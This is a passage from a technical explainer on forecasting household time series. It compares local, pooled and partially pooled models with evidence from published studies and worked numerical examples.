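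The exact shares are less reliable than the general pattern, for three reasons. The most important is that the local AR model had 15 lags, and so 16 coefficients to estimate from 60 observations. By the earlier formula, this raises the typical error by about 13%, which matches the observed gap for the threshold series. An AR(2) model would raise it by only 2 or 3%. If two lags describe the threshold series about as well as 15 do, a local AR(2) model would have an error of about 21.7%. The loss from scarce data would then be about 0.5 points instead of 2.7, slightly less than the loss from the linear form. Much of the measured loss from scarce data therefore comes from using so many lags, which a careful forecaster could avoid.

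The share of the loss attributed to scarce data also depends on the order of the comparison. Going from the local AR model to the local threshold model lowers the error by 1.63 points, and moving on to the pooled network lowers it by another 1.69. In this order, scarce data accounts for about half of the loss in the threshold series rather than 81%.

The network differs from the pooled AR model in more than its form. Hewamalage and colleagues trained it to minimise absolute error, had it forecast all 12 steps directly and took the median of ten trained networks. The AR models minimise squared error and use each forecast to make the next. These differences gave the network no visible advantage on the AR(3) series, but they may have helped it elsewhere. The results also depend on the choice of nonlinear model. On the short threshold series, the boosted trees had an error of 21.09%, hardly better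 than the pooled AR model, but on the short Mackey–Glass series their error was only 0.89%, lower than the network's.

### The same comparison on real series

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, compared local and pooled models on a large collection of real data. Their local models included auto.arima, automatic exponential smoothing and the Theta method. Their simplest pooled model was an AR model, which they fitted by least squares to all the series in a data set after rescaling each one. They gave the length of the seasonal cycle to the local models but not to this one.

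On the 617 monthly series from the M1 competition, the pooled model became more accurate with more lags. Its error fell by almost 30% between 12 and 13 lags, when it could first fully use the yearly cycle. At about 25 lags it was more accurate than all the local methods, including ARIMA. The pooled model had 25 coefficients in total, while auto.arima used about 1,600, or between two and three per series.

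The pooled AR model and ARIMA are both linear, so a better fit to nonlinear behaviour cannot explain this result. The pooled model was more accurate because it could use many more lags. Montero-Manso and Hyndman estimate that fitting an AR(40) model to a single series takes at least 80 observations, and realistically 10 to 100 times as many observations as coefficients. Three years of monthly household spending provide only 36 observations. However, a forecaster would have to choose 25 lags without seeing the test values, and with fewer lags the pooled model was less accurate than ARIMA.

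An experiment with a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, most closely resembles the simulations. The pendulum's motion is chaotic but contains little noise, and the series all come from the same physical process. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted linear AR models of the same order to each series separately and to all the series together, so only the pooling differed. The pooled model was more accurate at most orders.

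Montero-Manso and Hyndman's other test compares one-step-ahead errors on past and new data from the M1, M3, M4 and tourism competitions. The local models fitted the past data better than the pooled ones, but their errors rose more on new data. The pooled linear model's errors rose least. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that simple local models are flexible enough to describe most series, and that these models forecast worse because they fit the noise in the data.

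This supports the scarce-data explanation, but less firmly than the simulations do. A model fits past data better than new data even when its form is right, which is why the AIC includes a penalty. A model of the wrong form can show the same gap, so a good fit to past data does not prove that the form is right.

Other results show that the linear form matters once data are plentiful. In most of the competition data sets, pooled models with nonlinear terms or neural networks were more accurate than the pooled linear model. For the 23,000 yearly series in M4, a pooled model with 12 lags and their squares (24 coefficients) would have come second in the original competition. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also randomly divided the monthly M4 series into ten groups and fitted a separate AR model to each group. The forecasts improved even though each model had only a tenth of the data, so a single linear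 equation was evidently too rigid for that many series.

### Where pooling did not win

The pooled linear model did not beat ARIMA on every data set. On the 1,428 monthly series from M3, it never came close to the accuracy of the local methods in the main experiment, and a pooled neural network only roughly matched them. The shortest series limited the number of lags the pooled linear model could use, and its accuracy was still improving at that limit. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman kept only the series long enough for each lag order, the pooled linear model forecast more accurately than the local ones. In household data, a few very short records can therefore prevent a pooled model from using the lags it needs, unless the forecaster leaves them out or handles them another way.

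On two smaller data sets, one of 72 bank and artificial series and the other of just over 100 American macroeconomic indicators, the pooled linear model beat two of the three local methods but not the third.

The pooled linear model did most clearly worse than ARIMA when Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted a single one, with 12 lags, to all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly. Its MASE one step ahead was 0.928, 22% higher than auto.arima's 0.762. A pooled neural network had a MASE of 0.815, which fell to 0.760, almost the same as ARIMA's, after they added each series' frequency and other characteristics as inputs. When series differ this much, a simple pooled model reduces estimation error but adds error because it is too simple to fit them all well.

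Series with many zeros, here weekly profits from individual retail products and monthly sales of car parts, were also unusual in that adding lags made the pooled model worse. Versions with very few lags still beat the local methods by a wide margin. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) also found that pooled models generally did better on such data if they were not too complex. The pooled models' advantage was clearest in forecasts of unusually high demand, but on a measure based on squared error, local methods beat one of them on three of five data sets. Households have similar series, such as spending on furniture or car repairs.

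### From these series to households

Most of this evidence comes from simulated, business and economic series. The real data closest to household series that Montero-Manso and Hyndman used are three years of hourly electricity use by 370 customers. A pooled AR model was more accurate there than two local methods, and its error fell sharply once it included a full day of lags and again near a full week. They did not test ARIMA on these data. The closest local method subtracts a seasonal pattern and fits an AR model to the remainder. The records are also long, with 26,280 readings per customer.

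For a given model and record length, estimation error raises the MSFE by the same percentage in every home, but the loss from using the wrong form need not grow with the noise. If the linear form adds 4 to the MSFE, it raises the MSFE by 44% in a home where the noise variance σ² is 9, but by only 4% where σ² is 100. Scarce data should therefore account for a larger share of the loss in homes with very irregular use and short records than in smoother series.

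On a long record, by contrast, estimation error is small. With the 1,861 daily readings from an Erbil home, it accounts for less than 1% of MSFE even for an AR(15) model. If ARIMA does much worse than another model on a record of that length, scarce data is not a plausible reason, unless the ARIMA model includes a yearly cycle, which the record covers only five times.

The simulated threshold process may understate how much accuracy the linear form loses for some households. Above the threshold, its equation lowers the next values sharply, so the series seldom stays there for more than a few steps, whereas a family's absence can last two weeks. In the earlier example of a household with at-home and away regimes, a single AR(1) model's typical error one day ahead was about 22% higher than the threshold model's. In the simulation, the AR model's error was only 3% higher over 12 steps. Households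 are unlikely to behave like the logistic map or the Mackey–Glass equation, so the larger losses from the linear form on those series are not estimates for household data either.

The simulations also favor pooling because all 100 series in a group had the same coefficients, whereas real households differ from one another. When Hewamalage and colleagues gave each AR(3) series its own coefficients, the pooled AR(3) model did worse than the local one.

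## When learning from other households helps and when it hurts

Hewamalage and colleagues simulated two cases, one in which all the series had identical coefficients and one in which they had entirely separate ones. Real households lie somewhere between the two. Whether a forecaster should pool households depends on how much their coefficients differ and on how many readings each household has.

### Fitting one equation to many households

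Montero-Manso and Hyndman fit a pooled AR model with ordinary regression, in four steps:

1. Divide each series by its naive error, the average size of the change from one value to the next, so that large homes do not dominate.
2. Cut each series into rows. For an AR(2) model, a row holds two consecutive values and, as the target, the value that follows them.
3. Stack the rows from all households in one table.
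4. Run a single least-squares regression of the target column on the two lag columns.

Suppose home A used 20, 24, 18, 22 and 20 kWh on five days, and home B used 6, 8, 7, 10 and 8 kWh. The average daily change is 4 kWh in home A and 2 kWh in home B. After scaling, the stacked table looks like this:

| Home | Two days before | One day before | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| A | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
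| A | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| B | 3.5 | 5 | 4 |

An AR(2) model with a constant has three coefficients. Each home supplies only three rows, so a local model would fit them perfectly, including the noise. The two homes together supply six rows, and 100 homes with 20 readings each would supply 1,800. To forecast home A, the forecaster puts its last two scaled values into the equation and multiplies the result by 4.

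The regression uses only the three columns of numbers, so it has no information about which home a row came from. This causes trouble if the homes still have different levels after scaling, as they do here (5.2 on average in home A and 3.9 in home B). A high value yesterday can then mean either an unusual day or a home that always uses a lot. Suppose the true weight on yesterday's use is 0.2 in every home, and that levels vary as much between homes as daily use varies within a home. The pooled AR(1) weight is then

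(0.2 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.6

and the forecast carries over three times too much of any unusual day. Subtracting each home's average before stacking the rows prevents this.

### What a single equation can reproduce

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that one equation for hundreds of homes need not be more restrictive than a separate equation for each. A local method such as auto.arima is a fixed procedure that turns a history into a forecast, so two homes with identical histories get identical forecasts. A single lookup table that lists every history next to its forecast would therefore reproduce all the local forecasts, and a sufficiently flexible function can do the same.

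The argument works for forecasting because each series' history is both the input to the forecast and the data for fitting the local model, so the input contains everything that made the local models differ. It doesn't work for regression in general. Separate regressions for two cities might predict different rents for flats of the same size and age, and no single function of size and age could match both.

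A pooled model may need more lags than the local models. Suppose home A uses 20 kWh on an average day and home B uses 8 kWh, but both used 14 kWh on each of the last three days. Local AR(3) models would typically forecast more than 14 kWh for home A and less for home B. A pooled AR(3) model receives the same three numbers for both homes, so it must give the same forecast. With 30 lags, a pooled model could forecast half of yesterday's use plus half of the average over the last 30 days. If those averages are 20 and 8 kWh, the forecasts are 17 kWh for home A and 11 kWh for home B.

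A linear rule of this kind can adapt to a home's level but not to its persistence. To put more weight on yesterday's use in homes where high use tends to last, a model has to estimate the persistence from the lags and multiply yesterday's value by that estimate. A weighted sum cannot do this, but a neural network can approximate it. However, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, proving that a good pooled model exists does not make it easy to construct.

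### Why separate models are more complex together

Montero-Manso and Hyndman also derive a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. Suppose there are K households, each with the equivalent of N independent observations, and that errors lie on a scale from 0 to 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error on new data < error on past data + √[(log C + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)]

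Here C is the number of sets of forecasting equations the fitting procedure can choose from. If it chooses one pooled model from a list of 1,000 candidate equations, C is 1,000. If it chooses a separate equation from the same list for each of the K households, C is 1,000 to the power K. The logarithm of C then grows in proportion to the number of households, which cancels the benefit of the larger total sample.

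With 100 households, N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.05 for the pooled model and 0.42 for the local models. A pooled model can therefore be far more complex than any one local model with the same guarantee. For AR models, 100 local AR(3) models count as equivalent to one pooled model with 300 lags in this calculation.

These figures are worst-case limits, not expected errors, and a limit of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 is little guide to how local models usually perform. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that a better bound doesn't guarantee better forecasts. The comparison also assumes that the pooled model fits past data as well as the local models do and that households are independent, which a cold spell affecting every home would violate. For one household alone, the local model has the better bound because its equation only has to fit that household. The result is a good reason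 to try pooled models with many lags or nonlinear terms, but it doesn't establish whether pooling will help a particular group of homes.

### Estimation error against heterogeneity

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compare average errors instead of worst cases. (Panel data are repeated measurements of many households, firms or places.) With a large number of households, the average MSFE is

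local models: σ² + h/T

pooled model: σ² + Δ

The term h/T is the error added by estimating each household's coefficients from its own T observations. For an AR(p) model with a constant, the earlier formula for estimation error gives h ≈ (p + 1)σ². The term Δ is the error that pooling adds because households differ, measured as the average squared gap between the forecast from a household's true coefficients and the forecast from the pooled ones.

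Longer records reduce h/T towards zero but leave Δ unchanged, because more data make the pooled coefficients more precise without bringing them closer to those of an unusual household. Adding households that are as varied as the existing ones doesn't reduce Δ either. Pooling therefore gives the lower average MSFE only when T is below h/Δ.

For an AR(1) model, h is about 2σ². If Δ is 0.05σ², the break-even point is 2/0.05 = 40 observations. The table gives each MSFE as a multiple of σ².

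| Observations per household | Local | Pooled | Best weighted average of the two forecasts | Weight on the local forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.200 | 1.050 | 1.040 | 20% |
| 20 | 1.100 | 1.050 | 1.033 | 33% |
| 40 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.025 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.050 | 1.014 | 71% |
| 400 | 1.005 | 1.050 | 1.005 | 91% |

The weight in the last column is Δ/(Δ + h/T). This weight is best if the local model's estimation error is unrelated to the household's deviation from the pooled coefficients. That condition holds only roughly for AR models. At 40 observations, the local and pooled forecasts are equally accurate, and averaging them halves the avoidable part of the error.

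Δ depends on how widely the coefficients vary. Pesaran and colleagues calculate that Δ is only 0.117σ² for zero-mean AR(1) series, even when the coefficients are spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.8. For records of up to about 17 observations, pooling would then forecast better than a local AR(1) model that also has to estimate a constant. If the coefficients ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, roughly as in the Erbil homes, the same formula would give a Δ of 0.015σ² and a break-even point of about 130 observations, or just over four months of daily readings. Both calculations assume that the forecaster has removed the differences in level between homes. Otherwise Δ is larger and the break-even point is lower.

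The pooled weight also differs from the average of the households' weights. When the weights range from −0.2 to 0.8, their average is 0.30, but the regression gives about 0.38. Series with high weights swing further from their mean, so they have more influence on a least-squares fit.

The simulations with dissimilar series show the cost of pooling on longer records. Hewamalage and colleagues gave each of 100 series its own coefficients and scored the forecasts with the same symmetric percentage error as before:

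| Process | Observations per series | Best local linear model | Pooled linear model | Best pooled nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(3) | 180 | 19.93 | 21.72 | 20.88 |
| Seasonal AR | 240 | 21.20 | 22.02 | 22.15 |
| Chaotic logistic map | 600 | 27.56 | 27.63 | 27.45 |
| Threshold | 240 | 27.16 | 26.67 | 25.82 |
| Mackey–Glass | 240 | 10.87 | 11.95 | 6.76 |

For the AR(3) processes, the pooled model's error was 9% higher than that of the best local model, an AR(2). Since MSFE grows with the square of the typical error, this implies a Δ of very roughly 0.2σ². The break-even point would be about 20 observations against a local AR(3) model, which has four coefficients, and about 50 against a local AR(10) model, which has 11. Hewamalage and colleagues found that a pooled AR(10) model beat local AR(10) models on their shortest series, which had 18 observations, even though every series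 had different coefficients.

Extra lags did not help the pooled linear model, whose error was 21.72 with either 3 or 10 lags. The recurrent neural network's error fell from 21.78 with 3 lags to 20.88 with 10, closing nearly half of the gap to the local models. This fits the earlier argument that a pooled model needs both a longer memory and a nonlinear form to adapt to each series' persistence. The threshold series are an exception to the general pattern, because pooling improved the linear forecasts even with 240 observations and different coefficients. The local AR model for these series had 16 coefficients to estimate and fitted the two-regime process badly anyway.

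### Giving each household its own level

Partial pooling is a compromise between fitting each household separately and fitting one model to all of them. Its simplest form, which economists call fixed effects, gives each household its own constant but uses the same lag weights for all of them. It suits homes that differ mainly in size. With 20 readings per home and true lag weights between 0.1 and 0.5, estimating the home's level adds σ²/20 to the MSFE and sharing the lag weights adds 0.015σ². The total is about 1.07σ², compared with 1.10σ² for a local AR(1) model.

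Sharing the lag weights across households removes only part of the small-sample bias. Measuring each value against its own record's average still biases the estimated weight downward by about (1 + φ)/T, where φ is the true weight and T is the number of readings per household, however many households the forecaster adds. With φ = 0.6 and T = 20, sharing shrinks the bias from −0.14 to −0.08.

### Pulling estimates towards the group

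Empirical Bayes methods let the lag weights differ as well. They use the spread of the estimates across households to decide how far to pull each one towards the group average. For a single coefficient, the share that stays with the household's own estimate is

w = v/(v + s²)

where v is the variance of the true coefficients across households and s² is the sampling variance of the household's own estimate. For an AR(1) weight, s² is about (1 − φ²)/T.

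Suppose the true weights average 0.4 across homes, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so that v is 0.0225. A home with 20 readings has an estimated weight of 0.1. The sampling variance is 0.84/20 = 0.042, which gives w = 0.35 and an adjusted weight of

0.35 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.30

With 200 readings, w would be 0.84 and the adjusted weight would be 0.15. With the 1,861 readings of an Erbil home, w would be about 0.98, so the adjustment would hardly change the local estimate.

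The forecaster can estimate v even when every record is short. The variance of the estimates across homes is approximately v + s², so subtracting the average s² gives v. In the example, the estimates would have a variance of 0.0645, of which 0.042 is sampling noise.

Pesaran and colleagues use a simpler version that skips the subtraction and treats the whole spread of the estimates as true differences between households. In the example, this would raise w from 0.35 to 0.61 and pull the estimate only to 0.22. Their version therefore makes smaller adjustments on short records and misses some of the possible gain.

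The group average is also biased, because the local estimates it averages are all biased in the same direction. With a true average of 0.4 and 20 readings per household, the estimates would average about 0.29. One remedy is to fit the model again to each half of the record. Halving the record roughly doubles the bias, so doubling the full-record estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-record estimates removes most of it. Pesaran and colleagues use this method, called the half-panel jackknife, when they calculate weights for averaging local and pooled forecasts. But each half must be long enough to fit the model, and the correction adds noise.

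A fully Bayesian model would also require the forecaster to specify beforehand how the coefficients are likely to vary. Pesaran and colleagues found that the accuracy of such forecasts depended heavily on this choice.

### The Tweedie correction

Pulling every household towards one average works well if the true values form a single cluster. But if half the homes are small flats using about 8 kWh a day and half are family houses using about 20 kWh, the overall average of 14 kWh is typical of neither group.

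Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models*, developed a method for short records that handles this case. All households share the same lag weight, but each has its own level, and the forecaster assumes no particular shape for the distribution of levels. The method adjusts each estimated level with a formula named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie:

adjusted level = estimated level + s² × (slope of log p at the estimated level)

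Here p is the density of the estimated levels across households, in effect a smoothed histogram. If p is increasing at a household's estimate, more households lie just above that estimate than just below it, and the formula moves the estimate up. The forecaster needs only the distribution of the estimates, which is observable, and not the distribution of the true levels.

In the example, suppose daily use varies randomly around each home's level with a standard deviation of 5 kWh, and the true levels within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 kWh. One home averages 17 kWh over five readings, so s² is 25/5 = 5. Ordinary shrinkage towards 14 kWh lowers the estimate to 16.7 kWh. The Tweedie correction raises it to 19.0 kWh, because a home with this average is almost certainly a family house that had a few days of low use.

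When the estimates follow a single bell curve, the Tweedie correction gives exactly the same result as ordinary shrinkage. But it requires the slope of a density, which is hard to estimate where there are few households. It therefore needs a large group of households and is least reliable for the most unusual ones.

### Clustering

A cruder alternative is to sort the households into groups and fit one pooled model to each. Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe local and pooled models as the two extremes of this approach, with either one household per group or all households in one group. Households in the same group share the same coefficients, estimated only from that group's data. A household halfway between two groups gets the coefficients of one or the other, whereas partial pooling would give it something in between.

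Choosing the groups from the data also adds another way to fit noise. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 homes into two groups, and some of them will match past data well by chance. Groups based on outside information, such as the type of heating or the number of residents, avoid this problem.

Hewamalage and colleagues tested the value of such information by mixing series from four versions of the logistic map and giving the models a label for the version each series came from. The recurrent network's error fell from 38.27 to 36.68 and the boosted trees' error from 37.39 to 37.05, while the pooled linear model's error stayed at 38.89. A label in a linear regression only shifts the constant, so the lag weights remain the same for every group. To benefit from the label in a linear model, a modeller has to fit each group separately or add the label multiplied by each lag as predictors.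 The labels in this test were perfectly accurate, but information about a household's heating or size would not be.

### Partial pooling in simulations

Pesaran and colleagues compared the methods on simulated panels of 100 series. Each new value depended on the series' own constant, its last value, an outside variable and a random error. The table gives MSFE relative to local models (lower is better) when the last value and the outside variable were each one standard deviation from their averages. In the second and third rows, the effect of the outside variable also differed between series.

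| Range of the lag weights | Observations | Pooled | Own constants, shared weights | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all the same) | 20 | 0.744 | 0.752 | 0.804 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.867 | 0.949 | 0.849 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 1.049 | 1.388 | 0.881 |
| 0 (all the same) | 100 | 1.065 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.243 | 1.164 | 0.992 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 1.572 | 1.540 | 0.995 |

Pooling reduced the MSFE by about a quarter when records were short and the lag weights were identical, but raised it by 57% when records were long and the weights were very different. Empirical Bayes was slightly less accurate than pooling in the case that suited pooling best, but its average MSFE was never higher than that of the local models. With 100 observations, empirical Bayes was almost the same as local estimation, as the formula for w implies.

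### House prices and price indices

Pesaran and colleagues then tested the methods on two real datasets. The first contains quarterly changes in inflation-adjusted house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, with 128 forecasts for each area between 1991 and 2023. The model used each area's own last value and the latest averages for its neighbours, its region and the country. The second contains monthly inflation for 187 components of the American consumer price index, such as individual goods and services, with up to 599 forecasts for each component. That model used the component's values from 1, 2 and 12 months earlier and three general economic indicators. They re-estimated each model before every forecast, using the latest 60 observations.

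"Worst" in the table is the share of series for which a method had the highest MSFE of the eight methods tested.

| Method | House prices: MSFE relative to local | Better than local | Worst | Price indices: MSFE relative to local | Better than local | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | | 57% | 1 | | 44% |
| Pooled | 0.920 | 61% | 16% | 0.878 | 44% | 40% |
| Own constants, shared weights | 0.936 | 59% | 25% | 0.883 | 51% | 17% |
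| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.892 | 98% | 0% |
| Weighted average of local and pooled | 0.920 | 94% | 0% | 0.930 | 73% | 0% |

Local models ranked last for more series than any other method did, and first for fewer than 1% of series in each data set. The estimation-error formula predicts a loss about as large as the one observed. With 60 observations, estimating the coefficients should raise the MSFE by about 8% for the house-price model, which has five, and by about 12% for the price-index model, which has seven.

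The price indices also show that an average can mislead. The pooled model had the lowest average MSFE of all the methods, 12% below that of the local models, but it forecast 56% of the individual series less accurately than the local models did. Its large gains on a minority of volatile series outweighed its small losses on the majority. In significance tests on each series, the pooled model was clearly better than the local model for 35 components and clearly worse for 60. Empirical Bayes was clearly better than the local model for 134 components and clearly worse for none.

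A utility that judges its forecasts by average squared error could adopt a pooled model that makes the forecasts worse for most of its customers. If the utility needs a reliable forecast for every home, for example to control home batteries, partial pooling is safer.

The gains also depended on current conditions. When the predictors implied a house-price change close to an area's average, the pooled model's MSFE was 16% higher than the local models', while the empirical Bayes MSFE was still 4.5% lower. Errors in a local model's lag weights have little effect near the average, so pooling has less to correct, but the pooled model can still get the area's level wrong.

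The size of these gains may not carry over to households. A metropolitan price index averages over many homes and follows regional and national trends, which the model included as predictors. A single home's electricity use or spending is noisier, and its persistence may differ more from its neighbours'. Many household income or spending histories are also shorter than the 60 observations used here, so local estimation adds more forecast error for those households than it did in this case.

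## How much data flexible models need, and where it can come from

Pooling gives a linear model more data but leaves its form unchanged. When an ARIMA model fails on a household's short record, fitting a more flexible model, such as a neural network, to the same readings usually makes the forecasts worse. A record too short to estimate four coefficients well is also too short to estimate the shape of an unknown curve. A flexible model needs much more data, which can come from a longer record of the same home, from other homes, or from series unrelated to households.

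### Three flexible forecasts from twelve days

Suppose the household with an at-home and an away regime used 20, 17, 19, 23, 16, 20, 13, 9, 7, 8, 10 and 15 kWh on twelve days. These readings give eleven pairs of consecutive days, sorted here by the earlier day's use:

| Use on one day (kWh) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use on the next day (kWh) | 8 | 10 | 7 | 15 | 9 | 20 | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 | 16 |

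The latest reading is 15 kWh. The best possible forecast for the next day is 19.0 kWh, but an AR(1) model fitted to the eleven pairs forecasts 14.4 kWh.

A nearest-neighbour forecast averages what happened after the most similar past days. The three readings closest to 15 are 16, 17 and 13, and the days after them had 20, 19 and 9 kWh, so the forecast is

(20 + 19 + 9)/3 = 16.0 kWh

The closest reading alone would give a forecast of 20 kWh. Averaging k neighbours reduces the forecast's noise variance to σ²/k but also brings in less similar days, such as the third neighbour here, which is an away day.

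Kernel regression uses all the pairs and gives more weight to the closer ones:

forecast = Σ K(t) y(t+1) / Σ K(t), with K(t) = exp(−[y(t) − 15]²/(2h²))

The bandwidth h determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. The forecast is 18.2 kWh with h = 1 kWh and 15.6 kWh with h = 4 kWh. A narrow bandwidth makes the forecast depend on very few days, while a wide one mixes the two regimes.

A regression tree splits the pairs at the point that best separates high outcomes from low ones, which here lies between 13 and 16 kWh. The tree forecasts the average outcome on each side of the split, 18.0 kWh for days above it and 9.8 kWh for days below it. Boosting adds up many small trees. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) explains that each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees, using a random part of the training data. Forecasters usually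 add only a fraction of each tree's correction. If that fraction is a tenth, the forecast for a day above the split moves from the overall average of 14.3 kWh to 14.6 kWh after one tree. It would reach 17.8 kWh after 30 trees that all used the same split, so stopping early is a form of shrinkage that keeps the forecast closer to the overall average.

The tree does well here because the household really has two regimes and the record happens to contain both. In a record of pure noise, the tree would still find a best split, but its forecasts would be worse than the plain average. Nearest neighbours and kernel regression can only average past outcomes, so neither could forecast more than 23 kWh from this record, even after the family bought an electric car.

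Each added lag sharply reduces the number of similar past days available for a forecast. Suppose a forecaster counts a past day as similar if each lag falls within a window covering 20% of that lag's range. If the lags are independent and evenly spread, 20% of past days qualify with one lag, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Out of 50 days, that leaves 10, 2 and 0.4 similar days. Real lags are correlated, so the shortage is somewhat less severe.

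### How fast each kind of model learns

The choice of bandwidth determines how fast a flexible model improves with more data. For a smooth curve of p lags, the squared bias of kernel regression grows in proportion to h⁴. The number of days inside the window is proportional to n × hᵖ, where n is the number of observations, so the variance is proportional to 1/(n hᵖ). The sum is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(4+p)), and the squared estimation error then falls like

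n^(−4/(4+p))

For a linear model with a fixed number of coefficients, it falls like 1/n. The table leaves out the constants, which depend on the noise and on how sharply the curve bends.

| Observations | Linear model | Smooth curve, 1 lag | Smooth curve, 3 lags | Smooth curve, 7 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
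| Extra data needed to cut the error to a tenth | 10 times | 18 times | 56 times | 560 times |

A flexible model can still win, because its error keeps falling while the linear model's error levels off at the loss from its wrong form. To estimate when this happens, suppose that both models use three lags and that both constants equal 4σ², the value for an AR(3) model with a constant. The flexible model overtakes the linear one at roughly these lengths:

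| MSFE added by the linear form | Observations needed | Length of a daily record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of σ² | 35,000 | 96 years |
| 5% of σ² | 2,000 | 5.5 years |
| 10% of σ² | 565 | 19 months |
| 49% of σ² (the two-regime household) | 23 | 23 days |

The estimate in the last row is too optimistic. The formula holds for large samples, and most 20-day records of that household contain only one regime. The jump at 14 kWh also violates the assumption of a smooth curve. For mild nonlinearity, however, the table shows why a forecaster with a few months of daily readings should usually keep the linear model.

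### The learning curves of 2019

In 2018, Spyros Makridakis and two colleagues found that simple statistical methods beat machine learning on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) suspected that machine learning lost because the series were short, with only 66 to 144 observations each. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, they used real series to measure the effect of length.

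They took 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained ten methods on the first 18 values of each series and forecast the next one, then added one value to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series. Five of the methods were statistical, including auto.arima and exponential smoothing. The other five were machine learning methods that used the last ten values as inputs.

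The statistical methods ranked better on average up to about 144 observations, which confirms the 2018 finding for short series. With more training data, machine learning ranked better, except for forecasts up to 18 steps ahead, where it only matched the statistical methods. The table shows average ranks among the ten methods over the whole experiment, with 1 as the best.

| Method | One step ahead | Up to 18 steps ahead |
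|---|---|---|
| Rule-based regression (a relative of regression trees) | 5.11 | 4.95 |
| ARIMA | 5.26 | 4.77 |
| Exponential smoothing | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 5.39 | 5.74 |
| Penalised linear regression | 5.54 | 4.97 |
| Seasonal naive | 6.28 | 6.98 |

ARIMA came second even though about 87% of the one-step forecasts used more than 144 observations. Its deficit on longer series was therefore small, at least in ranks, which don't show how far apart the errors were. Penalised linear regression counted as machine learning, so the two groups didn't separate linear from nonlinear models. The machine-learning methods were bound to struggle at the start of the experiment, because 18 values with ten lags leave only eight rows of data. These results don't give a reliable threshold for households, whose series are noisier than many of the 90.

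Cerqueira and colleagues advised machine-learning practitioners to collect as much data as possible. Later studies, including simulations by Hewamalage and colleagues, found that this data can also come from other series.

### Flexible models with months of meter readings

Half-hourly meters supply enough data for flexible models of a single home. In *Forecasting Electricity Smart Meter Data Using Conditional Kernel Density Estimation*, Siddharth Arora and James Taylor used eight months of readings from 800 Irish homes and 200 small and medium-sized businesses. At each midnight in the last month, they forecast up to a week ahead using a moving six-month window of data.

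Kernel density estimation forecasts a whole distribution. It places a small bell curve on each past reading and adds the curves up, so the result can be skewed or have several peaks. The conditional version gives more weight to readings taken under similar conditions:

density at y, given x = Σ K(X(t) − x) K(Y(t) − y) / Σ K(X(t) − x)

Here Y(t) is a past reading and X(t) describes its circumstances, such as the half-hour of the week. The weight given to each reading also decreases with every week that passes.

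The versions differ mainly in how many readings they use for each forecast. Six months of data contain about 26 readings for each half-hour of the week. One version treats all weekdays as alike and both weekend days as alike, which raises this to about 130 readings for a weekday half-hour and 52 for a weekend one. It was among the most accurate for homes. The least accurate conditional kernel method for homes was a nonparametric version of seasonal autoregression, which conditioned on use in the same half-hour a week earlier. That reading was evidently less useful for forecasting than the time of day.

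Arora and Taylor compared these kernel methods with exponential smoothing that models daily and weekly cycles, not with ARIMA. For homes, the weekday/weekend kernel method had a slightly lower mean absolute error than exponential smoothing at nearly all horizons. Its advantage was larger in forecasts of the whole distribution, for which exponential smoothing assumed normal errors. For the businesses, whose weekly patterns were more regular, exponential smoothing did about as well as the best kernel method.

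The kernel models also used some information from other homes. The researchers chose the bandwidths and the rate of decay using at most 10% of the customers in each category, then applied the median values to the rest. Sharing these settings saves computing time and avoids having to estimate them from each home's noisy record.

Arora and Taylor used the distributions to choose among six electricity tariffs for 580 homes each week over four weeks, assuming that the families did not change their use. Choosing the tariff with the lowest average forecast cost saved money for 74% of homes compared with their assigned tariff. Choosing the tariff with the lowest 95th-percentile forecast cost, which the actual cost should exceed only 5% of the time, saved money for 92%.

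Ben Taieb, Huser and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting Uncertainty in Electricity Smart Meter Data by Boosting Additive Quantile Regression*, used longer records from the same Irish trial. They trained on 12 months of half-hourly readings, about 17,500 per home, and tested on the following five months in 1,000 homes. Quantile regression forecasts the level that use should stay below with a given probability τ. It does so by minimising the pinball loss:

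loss = τ × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher, and (1 − τ) × (forecast − outcome) if it is lower

For τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 when the outcome is 1 kWh above the forecast and 0.1 when it is 1 kWh below. The forecast with the lowest average loss therefore lies above 90% of outcomes.

Boosting built each quantile forecast in up to 200 steps. Each step added a small effect of a single input, either a straight line or a smooth curve, so boosting used a curve only where it improved the fit. The inputs were calendar variables, temperature, and use in the last 12 half-hours and at the same time on the two previous days. Every home needed 1,008 models, one for each combination of 21 quantiles and 48 horizons.

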